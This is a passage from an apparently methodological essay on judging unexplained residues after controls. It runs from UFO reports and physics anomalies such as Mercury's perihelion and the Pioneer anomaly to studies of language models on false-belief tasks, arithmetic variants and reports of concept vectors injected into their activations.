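Allan Hendry, an investigator at Hynek's own centre, came to doubt that anyone could separate the truly mysterious cases from the rest. Philip Klass, in a 1980 review from the Center for Inquiry, reports that Hendry admitted investigators had solved some apparently mysterious cases through "sheer luck". If so, many of the unsolved cases may have ordinary explanations that nobody was lucky enough to find. The sociologist Ron Westrum, in *The Promise Of Ufology*, answers that serious investigators care about patterns among the unexplained cases rather than individual cases. Patterns would be better evidence, but common errors also produce them, since many people misjudge the distance of a bright light in the same way.

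Alcock (2003), in *Give the Null Hypothesis a Chance*, points out that parapsychologists define telepathy and other psychic powers only by the absence of a normal explanation. They can't say when a power should be absent, so they can't compare conditions in which it could and could not operate. A claim that a language model has "some reasoning ability" has the same weakness if it is based only on whatever the controls leave.

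Unexplained cases can sometimes support a hypothesis, though Hoagland says they never can. Having some unexplained reports is about equally probable with or without alien visitors, so it has a likelihood ratio of about 1 and supports neither view. A residue of a particular size in a particular place can be much more informative.

### Three anomalies in physics

Mercury's *perihelion*, the point of its orbit closest to the Sun, moves around the Sun. Measured from the Earth, it advances by about 5,600 arcseconds a century (an arcsecond is 1/3,600 of a degree). About 5,025 of these come from a slow change in the direction of the Earth's axis, which shifts the point astronomers measure from. The pull of the other planets accounts for about 532. That leaves 43, or less than 1% of the total.

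Le Verrier put the unexplained part at 38 arcseconds in 1859, and Simon Newcomb put it at 43 in 1882. Le Verrier, who had already found Neptune, suggested that another unseen planet was the cause. Astronomers called it Vulcan, but repeated searches failed to find it. In 1894 Asaph Hall proposed changing the power of distance in Newton's law of gravity from 2 to 2.00000016, which fitted Mercury's motion but conflicted with the Moon's. The residue was real, but for more than fifty years the explanations people proposed for it were wrong.

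In 1915 Albert Einstein derived the missing advance from the general theory of relativity. For each orbit, in radians, it is

6πGM / (c²a(1 − e²))

where G is the gravitational constant, M is the mass of the Sun, c is the speed of light, a is the average of Mercury's greatest and least distances from the Sun, and e measures how stretched its orbit is. Astronomers already knew all these quantities, so Einstein had nothing to adjust. The result is about 0.1035 arcseconds per orbit, and Mercury completes about 415 orbits a century, which makes 43. The same formula gives 8.6 arcseconds a century for Venus and 3.8 for the Earth. The theory also implied that the Sun would bend passing starlight by 1.75 arcseconds, and two British expeditions measured roughly that amount during an eclipse in 1919.

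Dayton Miller's residue came from a search for the *ether*, the medium that physicists once thought carried light. In 1887 Albert Michelson and Edward Morley compared the speed of light in two perpendicular directions. The Earth travels round the Sun at about 30 kilometres a second, so its motion through the ether should have produced a clear difference. They found hardly any. Miller repeated the experiment on Mount Wilson in California, took more than 100,000 readings in 1925 and 1926, and reported a drift of about 10 kilometres a second. The effect depends on the square of the speed, so the effect he measured was about a ninth of what 30 kilometres a second would have produced. Miller also found that the direction of the drift changed regularly with the time of day, as expected if the Earth were moving through an ether.

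Other experimenters could not reproduce the result. Georg Joos, working in Germany with better protection against temperature changes, reported in 1930 that any ether drift was below about 1.5 kilometres a second. In 1955 Robert Shankland and colleagues re-examined Miller's records and attributed the effect partly to random variation and partly to uneven temperatures in the hut. The readings also drifted slowly, often by much more than the supposed signal. Miller subtracted this drift by assuming it was steady during each turn of the apparatus, but Thomas Roberts pointed out in 2006 that it was not, so the subtraction left some of it behind. Miller's correction was in effect a noisy control, and taking 100,000 readings could not remove the error it left.

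The Pioneer anomaly looked more convincing than Miller's drift. Radio signals from Pioneer 10 and Pioneer 11, which NASA launched in 1972 and 1973, showed the spacecraft slowing down slightly more than gravity could explain. In 2002 John Anderson and colleagues put the extra acceleration towards the Sun at (8.74 ± 1.33) × 10⁻¹⁰ m/s², more than six times its stated uncertainty. This residue seemed constant over the period studied and was about the same for both spacecraft. Some physicists proposed changes to the law of gravity to explain it.

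The spacecraft, however, had almost the same design. Each drew power from decaying plutonium, which gave off about 2,500 watts of heat at launch. Radiation carries momentum, so a craft that radiates more heat from one side is pushed slightly towards the other. An imbalance of about 65 watts would cause the anomaly. Anderson's team had considered heat but judged its effect too small. Slava Turyshev and colleagues later recovered more than twenty years of tracking data for Pioneer 10 and found that the acceleration was probably declining, as expected if it came from a cooling power source. In 2012 they published a detailed model of how the craft gave off heat, and once they allowed for this push, no significant anomaly remained.

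A physicist could not have worked out which of these residues to believe from their size or apparent stability. Mercury's was a tiny part of the total, and the two false ones also persisted for years. Miller's even had the kind of pattern that Westrum asks for. One difference is what happened to them under better measurement. Mercury's settled at 43 arcseconds and has stayed there through radar and spacecraft measurements. Miller's drift disappeared in better-protected apparatus, and the Pioneer acceleration turned out to be declining along with the heat. The definition of a stable residue requires tests like these, which could have removed the residue.

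The other difference is that general relativity gave the exact size of Mercury's residue and also predicted results elsewhere. Le Verrier could choose Vulcan's mass and orbit to fit his own figure of 38 arcseconds, so the fit was little evidence that Vulcan existed. Hoagland's rule would have been good advice for a believer in Vulcan in 1860, but a mistake if applied to Einstein's theory. The method of residues usefully directed attention to Mercury, although subtraction alone could not identify the cause. Shermer, who publishes *Skeptic* magazine, rightly says that every science has some anomalies, and that they show neither that the accepted theory is wrong nor that a rival is right. They can still be worth investigating when the accepted theory is safe, as the Pioneer anomaly was, because it led to a much better account of how heat pushes a spacecraft.

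For the invented model that still scores 63% after three controls, a proponent should therefore do more than report that 13 points remain. Suppose the proponent claims that the model can follow arguments with two premises but not with four, and predicts before testing that it will score about 76% on the short arguments and 50% on the long ones. If half the questions are of each kind, those scores average 63%, which accounts for the whole residue. A critic who thinks the model chooses conclusions that repeat a word from the last premise should predict that the score will depend on the repetition and not on the number of premises. New questions that vary the two separately would test both predictions without anyone having to decide whether the original series had levelled off.

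## Keeping the model fixed: false-belief tasks and school arithmetic

Writing new questions and publishing the results can take a year, and by then a newer model has often replaced the one in the original claim. If critics run the next control on the newer model, the result mixes the effect of the control, which tends to lower scores, with the effect of the newer model, which tends to raise them.

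Suppose three invented models, from 2022, 2024 and 2026, each take a two-option reasoning test in three forms.

| Model | Original questions | New questions | New questions, equal lengths |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2022 | 80% | 62% | 52% |
| 2024 | 92% | 78% | 66% |
| 2026 | 98% | 94% | 88% |

Under the controls, the 2022 model lost 28 of its 30 points above chance, and the 2026 model lost 10 of its 48. Someone who follows the dispute as it unfolds may miss these losses, because they may see only the diagonal, where each new test is paired with a newer model: 80% for the 2022 model on the original questions, 78% for the 2024 model on new ones, and 88% for the 2026 model under both controls. Each row shows what the controls do to one model, and each column shows how much better the newer models are at one test.

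The opposite error is just as easy to make. If a critic ran both controls on the 2022 model, perhaps because it was cheap to run, and compared the result with the 2026 model's 98%, they would report a drop of 46 points.

We can't separate the two trends using only the diagonal, which rises from 80% to 88%. If we change the questions first, the score falls 28 points and then rises 36; if we change the model first, it rises 18 and then falls 10. The results differ because the controls lower the newer model's score less than the older model's, which we can see only in the full table.

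Real tables of this kind have gaps because companies withdraw old models. They are also biased, because a control published in 2023 may be in the training text of a 2026 model. A new row therefore needs new questions that apply the same control, and any older models that still run should answer them too.

### The false-belief task

David puts some wine in the garage and goes out to buy snacks. While he is away, Marta moves the wine to the fridge. When David comes home, where does he think the wine is?

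The answer is the garage, and reaching it requires separating David's belief from the facts. Psychologists have used such *false-belief tasks* since the 1980s to study *theory of mind*, the ability to reason about what others know, believe and want. Children usually begin to pass them at about four. In another version, a container of ice cream is labelled "jam". Anna, who has never seen it before, reads the label and is delighted. Someone asked what Anna loves eating should answer jam, because that is what she thinks she has found.

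The psychologist Michal Kosinski gave stories like these to a series of language models. GPT-4 solved the container version 90% of the time, and Kosinski suggested that theory of mind might have emerged in language models without anyone intending it. In 2023 Tomer Ullman replied with small changes to the stories that should reverse the answer. If the container is transparent, for example, Anna can see the ice cream, so she must love ice cream. GPT-3.5 still gave "jam" a probability of 95%. Natalie Shapira and colleagues then tested many stories with transparent containers, and GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 each got only 18.8% right.

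Pi, Vadaparty and colleagues (2025), in *Dissecting the Ullman Variations with a SCALPEL*, tried to find the step where the models went wrong. They kept the models fixed and added a few words to the transparent-container stories, each time supplying one inference the models might have been missing. Every version had 14 stories, and each model answered each story 20 times.

| Words added to the story | GPT-3.5 | GPT-4 |
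|---|---|---|
| None | 22% | 20% |
| Anyone can see inside the container | 19% | 20% |
| Anna reads the label, then looks at the container | 37% | 40% |
| She looks and recognises what is inside | 54% | 90% |
| She looks and recognises what the label says | not tested | 27% |
| She looks and visualises what is inside | not tested | 56% |

Guessing between jam and ice cream would score 50%, so at 20% GPT-4 was presumably going by the label. Spelling out what "transparent" means made no difference. Saying that Anna recognised the contents raised GPT-4 to 90%, the score Kosinski had reported for the ordinary stories. Pi and colleagues added the last two versions to check that the improvement did not come merely from a longer story or from any mention of Anna's mind. The longer story alone added only about 7 points, but saying that she visualised the contents produced about half of the full improvement.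 (GPT-3.5 has no scores there because the version they had used was no longer available.)

Pi and colleagues regard the missing step as common sense: people recognise what they see. But inferring what people know from what they can see is a large part of theory of mind, and the helpful sentence gives the model that inference. GPT-4 could infer what Anna liked from what she knew, but could not reliably infer what she knew from what she saw. Whether the second inference is only an auxiliary demand depends on how the claim is worded. Kosinski's suggestion was broad enough to include that inference, so the failure counts against his suggestion.

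### The same alterations across several models

In *Understanding Artificial Theory of Mind*, Nickel, Schrewe and colleagues (2026) tested six open models from 2023 and 2024 on false-belief tasks. They wrote seven new scenarios and altered each in up to ten ways, five of them taken from Ullman. The table shows the models' scores on the unaltered stories and on four of the alterations, when they answered without writing out any reasoning.

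| Model | Unaltered | Transparent container | "On" instead of "in" | Label the character can't read | Irrelevant details |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 70B | 62% | 29% | 20% | 13% | 57% |
| Vicuna 33B | 27% | 69% | 40% | 38% | 50% |
| Mixtral 8x7B | 93% | 7% | 20% | 50% | 64% |
| Yi 34B | 43% | 43% | 60% | 25% | 64% |
| DBRX | 79% | 43% | 38% | 63% | 64% |
| Llama 3 70B | 100% | 43% | 20% | 25% | 100% |

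Mixtral scores high on the unaltered stories and low on those with transparent containers, while Vicuna does the reverse. A fixed strategy could explain both patterns. A model that always assumed the character was mistaken would get every unaltered story right and every transparent one wrong, and a model that always named the true contents or location would do the opposite. Either model's two scores would average 50%. Mixtral's average 50% and Vicuna's 48%, so there is no sign that either can tell the two situations apart. A critic who had tested Vicuna only with transparent containers might have credited it with a modest ability.

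Llama 3 does better, averaging 71%. The percentages suggest that each cell is based on 14 questions or fewer, so the 95% interval for that average runs from about 53% to 85%. Llama 3 probably distinguishes the two situations, but the interval is too wide to show how well.

Llama 2 and Llama 3 come from the same company, so their rows also give some idea of the model trend. Llama 3 scored 38 points higher than Llama 2 on the unaltered stories and 43 higher with irrelevant details, but only 14 higher with transparent containers and no higher when an object was on a container instead of in it. In the invented table, the controls lowered the newer model's score less than the older model's, but here some of them lowered it more, so the improvement on ordinary stories greatly overstates the improvement on harder ones.

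Asking the models to track the character's belief sentence by sentence raised their average from 67% to 90% on the unaltered stories and from 36% to 61% on stories in which a known trickster gives the character false information, but lowered it from 33% to 24% on the "on" stories. Nickel and colleagues conclude that none of the models has a robust theory of mind, which fits the table. But they did not test people on the altered stories, some of which are fairly intricate, so we don't know how well people would do on them.

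### Models that reason before answering

Nickel and colleagues left out reasoning models because they needed to control the format in which models showed their working. De Haan, van der Putten and van Duijn (2026) tested several in *Reasoning Promotes Robustness in Theory of Mind Tasks*. They wrote 14 new stories, two for each of seven alterations, because Ullman's had been public for years. A model got full marks for a correct answer with correct reasoning, and half marks if its reasoning came close or if it corrected itself when asked to explain.

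Their most useful comparison is between Anthropic's Claude with and without reasoning before it answers, which keeps almost everything else fixed. On ordinary false-belief stories, Claude got full marks both ways. With reasoning, it got full marks on ten of the fourteen altered stories and scored zero on the other four. Without reasoning, it averaged 70% on those ten and again scored zero on the other four.

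The four failures were the two stories with transparent containers and the two that used "on" instead of "in". GPT-5, DeepSeek R1 and Grok 3 mini failed them too, though GPT-5 got half marks for the transparent containers. In one story, Adu leaves a flower on a chest and goes to school, and Lin moves it onto a suitcase in the same room. Claude's reasoning treated this as a classic false-belief task and concluded that Adu would look on the chest. It did not account for the flower being in plain view when Adu walked in.

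de Haan and colleagues think these alterations are hard because the solver has to picture the scene. That may be right, but a model that had learned to recognise the standard plot would make the same mistake. The method that Pi and colleagues used could help here. If saying that Adu glances round the room were enough to correct the answer, the trouble would lie in working out what Adu sees. There is also some doubt about the answer key, since a person coming home might head for the chest out of habit. With only two stories per alteration and no human scores, the four failures are a good reason for a larger test and not much more.

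De Haan and colleagues conclude that reasoning makes models more consistent at finding answers they could already reach, but does not give them a new kind of social understanding. The comparison between Claude's two settings supports the first claim but can't establish the second, because the score would rise whether Claude was using an old ability more consistently or had a somewhat better one.

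They also reproduce results that Hyunwoo Kim and colleagues published in 2025, from a test that includes stories in which the character's belief is true. GPT-4o got 38.5% of the false-belief questions right and 80.5% of the true-belief ones. OpenAI's reasoning model o3-mini, at its highest effort, got 99.5% and 28.5%. The false-belief score was 61 points higher, but the average of the two scores rose by just 4.5 points, from 59.5% to 64%. The reasoning model seems to have answered most questions as if the character's belief were false.

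Still, o3-mini was better than GPT-4o at telling false-belief stories from true-belief ones. If we treat a wrong answer about a true belief as a false alarm, d′ rises from about 0.6 for GPT-4o to about 2.0 for o3-mini. The second figure is uncertain because d′ is very sensitive to small changes in rates near 1, such as 99.5%. o3-mini showed both more discrimination and more bias, and neither the false-belief score nor the average is enough on its own to show this.

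### Testing for a causal model of minds

A person who understands why David goes to the garage should also be able to infer beliefs and desires from actions, and to apply the same understanding to stories that have nothing to do with wine. Muchovej, Royka and colleagues (2026) tested for this directly in *GPT-4o Lacks Core Features of Theory of Mind*. They argue that a theory of mind is a causal model of how beliefs and desires lead to actions, so even if it doesn't resemble the human one, it should give coherent predictions, apply to different settings and work in both directions.

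The first setting is a room with a box beside the character and a basket about 50 steps away. Each holds apples, oranges or both. The character likes or dislikes each fruit and has beliefs, which may be wrong, about what each container holds. Covering every combination took 243 questions about which container the character would open. GPT-4o's answers agreed better with rules that used beliefs, desires and distance than with rules that left some of these out. The test was easy, though, because the full rules predict the nearby box 85% of the time.

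The second setting has the same structure, but the character chooses between a film that starts in 5 minutes and one that starts in 90. Every question about fruit has a counterpart about action films and romances. If one causal model produced both sets of answers, GPT-4o's probabilities in one setting should closely predict those in the other, but the correlation was only 0.48. When GPT-4o worked backwards from an action, the correlation between settings was 0.78 for its inferences about beliefs and only 0.18 for those about desires.

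Muchovej and colleagues then checked whether GPT-4o's explanations of actions matched its predictions, and often they did not. For example, GPT-4o might explain an action by saying that the character liked oranges, but not predict the same action for a character who liked oranges.

This is a demanding control, since no single wording cue would make all the answers fit together. But a correlation of 0.48 is hard to judge without knowing how high it could have been. When nearly all the predictions are the same, there is little variation to correlate, and small changes of wording add noise. The two settings also may not be quite equivalent. Someone who would walk 50 steps to avoid an orange might well sit through a romance to avoid a 90-minute wait. Repeating the fruit questions in different words would show how consistent GPT-4o's predictions are when the setting stays the same. If that correlation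 were 0.9, the drop to 0.48 would be strong evidence that its predictions do not carry over to the new setting. If it were 0.5, the change of setting would have made almost no difference.

The mismatch between the two directions within one setting is harder to dismiss. The May 2024 version of GPT-4o seems not to have used a single consistent model of minds in these tasks. Muchovej and colleagues expect other models to perform similarly, but each one needs its own row in the table.

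### How much of the human effect can models predict?

The controls so far test how much of a model's success has a simpler explanation. Researchers can also test how much of *people's* success a language model can account for. The motive comes from psychology, where some researchers think that children learn about minds partly from language. A system that has learned only from text offers a way to estimate how much children could learn about minds from text alone.

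In *Language Statistics and False Belief Reasoning*, Trott, Taylor and colleagues (2026) tried this with 41 open models from five families. They used 192 versions of 12 stories, including the one about David and Marta. In half of the versions, the character knows the object has moved. Each version ends with an unfinished sentence, such as "David thinks the wine is in the", and the researchers compared the probabilities each model assigned to the old and new locations.

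For 14 of the 41 models, these probabilities depended reliably on what the character knew. The average accuracy was 56.4%, and the best model, a version of OLMo 2 with 13 billion parameters (the adjustable weights in the network), got 74.5%. The 613 people who each completed one story got 82.7%, so the best model's margin over chance was about three quarters of theirs. Larger models generally did better, and accuracy rose by about 8 points with each tenfold increase in parameters.

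For the reverse control, Trott and colleagues built a statistical model that predicts each person's answer from a language model's probabilities and from details of wording, such as which location the story mentions first. They then added whether the character knew about the move. If the language model's probabilities fully accounted for how the character's knowledge affected people's answers, this addition would not improve the predictions. It improved them considerably for all 41 language models. A supplementary test of seven larger models, with up to 72 billion parameters, gave the same result.

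The experiment can't show that the rest of the human effect comes from what people add to language, such as experience of the physical world, social life or an inborn ability, because a particular model's probabilities are a rough measure of what text contains. OLMo's explained only 26% of the variation in people's answers from story to story. Controlling for them is like controlling for guessing skill with a short quiz, which leaves part of the artefact behind. A better model might remove more of the human effect, and the sample left out the leading commercial models. Trott and colleagues leave open what explains the rest.

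If a future model did remove all of it, that would show that training on text can be enough to produce the human pattern, but not that people produce it in the same way. It also would not show that only shallow word statistics were involved, because a model that had learned from text to keep track of beliefs would predict people's answers very well.

The method gives a more positive result for another effect. People named the old location more often when the sentence said that David "thinks" the wine is somewhere than when it said he "looks for" it there. Most of the models had the same tendency, and the human effect fell almost exactly in the middle of theirs, so experience of language could be enough to produce at least this effect. Perhaps writers often use "thinks" when the thought is wrong, and both people and models learn this.

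### School arithmetic

The dispute over arithmetic has gone much the same way. In 2021 OpenAI published GSM8K, a set of school word problems, and within a few years the best models could solve nearly all of them. *GSM-Symbolic* (2024), by researchers at Apple, turned questions from the set into templates whose names and numbers could be changed. Models that could answer one version of a question sometimes failed another, and their scores tended to fall when the numbers changed.

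The researchers also added a sentence that sounds relevant but doesn't affect the answer. In an invented example, Rosa picks 20 apples on Monday and 30 on Tuesday, and five of Tuesday's apples are rather small. She has 50 apples, but a model may subtract the five small ones and get 45. Scores fell much further on this test than when the researchers changed only the names and numbers.

This mistake is informative because a model that had learned to turn each number in a question into a step of the calculation would make it. But the extra sentence tests more than arithmetic. People normally mention only what matters, so a pupil might reasonably suspect that small apples are not supposed to count. Giving schoolchildren the same questions would show how much of the drop comes from reading the question this way. The effect of irrelevant details also varies with the task, and they hardly changed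 the models' average score on Nickel and colleagues' false-belief stories.

A high score on these questions from a model released in 2026 would need careful interpretation. The templates have been public for two years, and filling in new numbers does not help if the model has learned to expect an irrelevant sentence. Researchers would have to write new kinds of distraction and, where they still can, test the 2024 models on them too.

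*Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues, 2026), a benchmark that Google published in November, provides the broadest recent evidence on small variations of easy questions. It has 544 questions that most people can answer, in groups of four closely related ones. One asks how many of the mugs at the front of a picture have no steam rising from them. The results provide a good deal of evidence about consistency but little about word problems in particular, because only three of the 136 groups test ordinary arithmetic and 73% of the wrong answers came from problems with visual perception.

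The five best of 18 models answered 96% to 98% of the questions correctly on a single try, and they could solve every group of related questions when one success in several tries was enough. When they had to answer every question in a group correctly on every try, their average fell to 85.8%. Across all 18 models, the gap between solving a group at least once and solving it consistently ranged from 7.6 to 80.1 percentage points.

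Some of this gap is unavoidable. A model that is right 97% of the time, with each try independent of the others, gets four in a row right only 89% of the time, even though there is no particular question it cannot do. Another model with the same 97% accuracy might fail the same few questions every time, which would suggest a missing ability. The two models need different remedies, so a ledger should record whether the errors fall on the same questions each time. The claim at the top should also specify whether "can solve" means once, usually or always.

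Leading models have also made significant progress on this benchmark in the past six months, according to Google's *We're launching Humanity's First Exam and a Kaggle hackathon*. Kelly and colleagues' choice of questions may exaggerate this progress. They built each group from a question that at least one of five models had got wrong in May or June 2026. The questions therefore target those five models' weaknesses, so a later model with different weaknesses would score higher even if it were no more reliable overall.

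Researchers have meanwhile used AI to prove the Riemann hypothesis, perhaps the most famous problem in mathematics, and Kelly and colleagues also mention AI-assisted, computer-checked progress on the Navier–Stokes problem, which concerns fluid flow. These results refute the claim that AI could never contribute to serious mathematics. They do not show that GPT-4 could reason its way through school arithmetic, as was claimed in 2023, because the systems that do mathematics now have different weights and training. Their success is compatible with GPT-4 having relied heavily on familiar patterns. Finding out whether it did would require giving GPT-4 new questions or going back to the answers it gave at the time.

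## A worked case: can models report thoughts injected into them?

Chatbots readily describe their own thoughts, but they may only be imitating the many people who describe theirs in the training text. To test this, Lindsey (2026) put a known thought into a model and asked whether it had noticed anything (*Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models*, first published by Anthropic in October 2025). The best Claude models sometimes said yes and named the thought correctly.

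Several other groups have since added controls. They used different models, and some used different tasks, so it is easy to mistake a result about one claim for a result about another.

### Lindsey's experiment

A language model processes text in a series of layers, often dozens of them. At each layer, every token has its own long list of numbers, its *activations*, which the layer adjusts and passes on. To find the activations that stand for bread, Lindsey gave Claude the request "Tell me about bread", recorded the activations at one layer just before the reply, and subtracted the average for the same request about other words. The result is a concept vector. *Concept injection* adds it to the activations at that layer while the model is doing something else:

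new activations = old activations + strength × concept vector

A weak injection has no visible effect, and a very strong one makes the model ramble about bread or produce gibberish.

In the prompt for the main experiment, a researcher tells the model that they can inject "thoughts" into it and will do so on half of the trials. The researcher then asks, "Do you detect an injected thought? If so, what is the injected thought about?" On injection trials, the injection starts just before this question and continues throughout the answer. An answer counts as a success only if it is coherent, says yes, names the right concept and reports noticing something before it mentions the concept. Without that last requirement, a model could succeed by writing "bread" and then working out from its own words that something was wrong.

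Lindsey injected 50 concepts. Claude Opus 4 and 4.1, then Anthropic's most capable models, succeeded about 20% of the time at the best injection strength and layer, which was about two thirds of the way through the model. With no injection, they raised no false alarms in 100 trials. If 20% means 10 of the 50 concepts, the 95% interval for the success rate is about 11% to 33%, while no false alarms in 100 trials is compatible with a true rate of up to nearly 4%. The effect is therefore statistically significant, but the models usually failed.

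Lindsey sets four criteria for introspective awareness:

1. The model's description of its state is accurate.
2. The description depends causally on the state, so that a different state would have led to a different description.
3. The influence is internal, meaning that the model has not just read its own earlier words.
4. The model represents the state as its own state ("a thought about bread") and has not merely become more likely to say "bread".

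The experiment tests the first three fairly directly. Lindsey claims only indirect evidence for the fourth, which comes from asking the model a yes-or-no question. Pushing the model towards the word "bread" does not by itself make it say "yes".

An injection might also push the model towards "yes", so Lindsey injected the same vectors while asking Opus 4.1 unrelated questions to which it normally answers no. The injections did not make it say yes more often. The model may instead have claimed to detect a thought because this let it talk about the concept, so Lindsey changed the prompt to let it talk about any concept if it detected nothing. The success rate was still 18%.

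Some of Lindsey's other results suggest that noticing an injection and naming it are separate abilities. Sufficiently strong random vectors, which stand for no concept, led Opus 4.1 to report a thought on 9 of 100 trials. Reversed concept vectors worked about as well as ordinary ones. In both cases, the words the model claimed to notice followed no visible pattern. A model can also name a concept without noticing the injection. One answer after an injection of "ocean" was "I don't detect an injected thought. The ocean remains calm and undisturbed."

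The ledger therefore needs two claims at the top. The first is that Opus 4.1 *notices* injections, meaning that under this prompt and at the best setting, it reports a thought more often with an injection than without one. If the same injections produced "yes" at least as often on comparable questions, that would count against this claim. The second is that Opus 4.1 names the concept *by inspection*, because it has registered what the injection was about. The injection also makes the concept's name more likely in almost any answer, an effect called *steering*. If steering alone produced the right word just as often, the correct names would not support the second claim. Lindsey's 20% counts only answers that both report a thought and name it, so it is not enough by itself to settle whether either claim is true.

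### Does the injection just make the model say yes?

In *Detecting the Disturbance*, Hahami, Sinha and colleagues (2026) used a more sensitive measure on Llama 3.1 8B, a small open model. They injected concepts into a sentence and asked the model whether it had detected an injected thought there. They compared its *logits* (the raw scores that determine how probable each word is) for "YES" and "NO" instead of waiting for an answer. With no injection, the logit for "NO" was 3.96 higher than for "YES", making "NO" about 52 times as probable.

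At the first layer and the highest strength, injections moved the balance towards "YES" by 3.19 on average. After adjusting for the model's initial preference for "NO", Hahami and colleagues could have reported 97.3% accuracy at detecting injections. But the same injections moved the balance by 3.22 on unrelated questions such as "Can humans breathe underwater without equipment?" Over all 40 combinations of layer and strength, the shifts on the two kinds of question correlated at 0.999 and differed by 0.01 on average. The push towards "YES" did not depend on the question's content. It was also too small to change the typical answer, since "NO" still led by 0.77.

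Lindsey's control could miss such a push because it only counts answers. Suppose an injection moves every question 3 logits towards "yes". Claude's answer will change if "no" was ahead by 2 logits, but not if it was ahead by 8. If "no" was ahead by 2 on the question about injected thoughts and by 8 on the unrelated questions, the control will show no change even though the push explains the whole effect. Anthropic could check this by reporting the logits, or by choosing unrelated questions on which Claude is equally close to saying "yes".

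None of this shows that such a push explains Claude's answers. Llama 3.1 8B is a much smaller model, and Hahami and colleagues suggest that introspection may appear only at larger scales.

They also designed tasks in which a push towards "yes" would not help the model. In one, they listed ten sentences, injected a concept into one of them and asked the model which it was. They injected each sentence in turn, so a preference for certain positions could not raise the score. The model chose correctly up to 88% of the time, against 10% for guessing. In another task, they made injections of different strengths into two sentences, and the model picked the stronger one up to 83% of the time, against 50% for guessing. The model could do both tasks only when the injections were in the early layers. The 88% is the best result from 77 combinations of layer and strength, but each combination was tested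 with hundreds of predictions, so luck can explain very little of the 78-point lead over guessing.

Llama's answers evidently depend on where the disturbance is. It is less clear whether Llama recognises a disturbance, because it was told in the prompt that one sentence contains an injected thought. An injection might make that sentence's number the most likely answer to any question about the list, just as it made "yes" more likely for any yes-or-no question. A control for this would be to keep the injection but ask which sentence is the funniest. If Llama still tended to choose the disturbed sentence, its success at locating injections would be much weaker evidence that it recognises them.

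### Questions about another model

Lederman and Mahowald (2026), in *Emergent Introspection in AI is Content-Agnostic*, repeated Lindsey's experiment on two of the largest open models, Qwen3-235B and Llama 3.1 405B, with 821 concepts. Neither model reported an injected thought when there was none, but with only 30 such trials for Qwen and 50 for Llama, the true false-alarm rates could be as high as about 12% and 7%. With an injection, the share of coherent answers that reported a thought depended on the layer and peaked at 54% for Qwen and 32% for Llama. The models named the concept correctly much less often, with peaks of 14% and 13%.

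Injections did little to push the models towards "yes" on unrelated questions. Lederman and Mahowald also estimated the balance between "yes" and "no" inside the models and found that injections mostly moved it towards "no" on these questions. The explanation that worked for Llama 3.1 8B therefore does not apply to these larger models.

They then tried questions more like the original. They showed the model a transcript in which a researcher asks a different AI model about injected thoughts, then asked whether that second model had received one. They injected the thought into the model being questioned, which had no evidence about the second model. At many layers, it answered yes about the second model as often as it had about itself.

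Qwen also answered yes to stranger questions. Lederman and Mahowald told it that a researcher could give it the sensation of having hands, then asked whether it had hands it could feel. With injections at layer 30 and the highest strength, it answered yes 29% of the time. When they asked whether Donald Trump was injecting thoughts into a cow, it answered yes 16% of the time, although it had always answered no without an injection.

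The fairer baseline for Qwen is therefore how a disturbed model answers a similar question when the correct answer is no, rather than the zero false alarms from an undisturbed model. Qwen's 54% at layer 30 is about 25 points above the 29% for the question about hands. This gap is approximate, because the 54% averages over five strengths and the 29% comes from one.

The question about another model may be a bad control because it may remove some of the ability being tested. If Qwen noticed a disturbance in itself while reading a transcript about injected thoughts, and took it as a sign that the researcher was injecting thoughts that day, it would say yes about the other model because of what it had noticed in itself. This objection applies much less to the question about the cow.

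### Prompt length and the choice of layers

At some of the earlier layers, Qwen reported thoughts in itself far more often than in the other model. In an earlier version of their paper, Lederman and Mahowald took this gap as evidence of "direct access", meaning that Qwen was drawing on its own state rather than inferring from the conversation that an injection was likely.

They later noticed that the prompts also differed in length. The question about Qwen itself was a short live exchange, while the question about the other model came with a long transcript. They then wrote equally long prompts about Qwen, which described the transcript as a conversation between a researcher and "yourself". At the early layers, Qwen now reported thoughts in itself about as rarely as it had in the other model. The gap seemed to come from prompt length, although the new prompts had also replaced the live question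 with a quoted one.

Next they shortened the question about another model. They asked Qwen whether it detected thoughts that a researcher was injecting into "Chat", a second participant in the conversation. Qwen said yes far more often than it had with the long transcript, but at many layers it still said yes significantly less often than when asked about itself. The remaining gap supports direct access. Lederman and Mahowald nevertheless say they are less confident than before, because the results are so sensitive to the prompt and because a conversation with an extra participant was an unfamiliar format for the model.

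The problem affects more than one comparison because the researchers used the long transcript to choose which layers and strengths to test later. They ran several later tests only at settings where Qwen seldom said yes about the other model. Choosing settings after seeing a control's results can make the remaining effect look larger than it is.

Part of the inflation is luck. The Qwen experiment covered 75 combinations of layer and strength, with 821 concepts at each. If there were no real gap between the two questions at any combination, the widest of the 75 measured gaps would still average about 6 points, which is too small to explain an advantage of 25 points. Luck matters more in small experiments. If ten settings each had a true success rate of 15%, and a researcher tried each on a separate set of 50 concepts, the best would score about 23% on average. Lindsey's 20% also comes from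 the best setting, so the true rate there may be somewhat lower.

The other part would remain however many trials Lederman and Mahowald ran. By choosing the layers where Qwen seldom said yes about the other model, they also chose the layers where the long transcript did most to suppress such answers. A gap caused by prompt length would be just as wide if they repeated the experiment with new concepts. Exposing it requires a new control without the same fault. The questions about hands and the cow are such controls, since both are short live exchanges, and Qwen still said yes to them less often than it reported injected thoughts. This result is better evidence that Qwen notices injected thoughts than the original comparison with the other model.

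### Why the models say "apple"

When Qwen reported a thought but named the wrong concept, it answered "apple" 75% of the time. "Apple" was also Llama's most common wrong answer, at 21%. Even excluding "apple", Qwen's wrong answers tended to be more concrete and more pleasant than the injected concepts. Lederman and Mahowald conclude that the models detect that something is unusual but not what it is, and fall back on a default word.

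The wrong guesses were unrelated to the concepts partly because of the scoring. Another model marked the answers and was instructed to accept anything related, such as "weather" for lightning, so near misses counted as correct. But near misses cannot have been common, because the rate of correct names never exceeded 14% even with this lenient marking.

Three further experiments separated naming from noticing:

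- They replaced the "Ok" with which the model acknowledges the instructions by the name of the concept. This raised Qwen's rate of correct names by up to 18 points and its rate of reported thoughts by at most 11.
- They stopped the injection at the end of the question. Qwen reported thoughts almost as often as before, but at the later layers it mentioned the injected concept much less.
- They measured how soon the names appeared. "Apple" came about 12 words into Qwen's answer, while the right word took about 15 words for injections at layer 20 and 43 at layer 35.

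Steering would produce roughly this pattern. The model reports detecting something, and if it does not output "apple", the continuing injection eventually makes it produce the right word. This explanation is weaker for layers 20 to 40, where stopping the injection made no significant difference to how often Qwen mentioned the concept. The injection may still have influenced the answer there through activations the model stored while reading the question.

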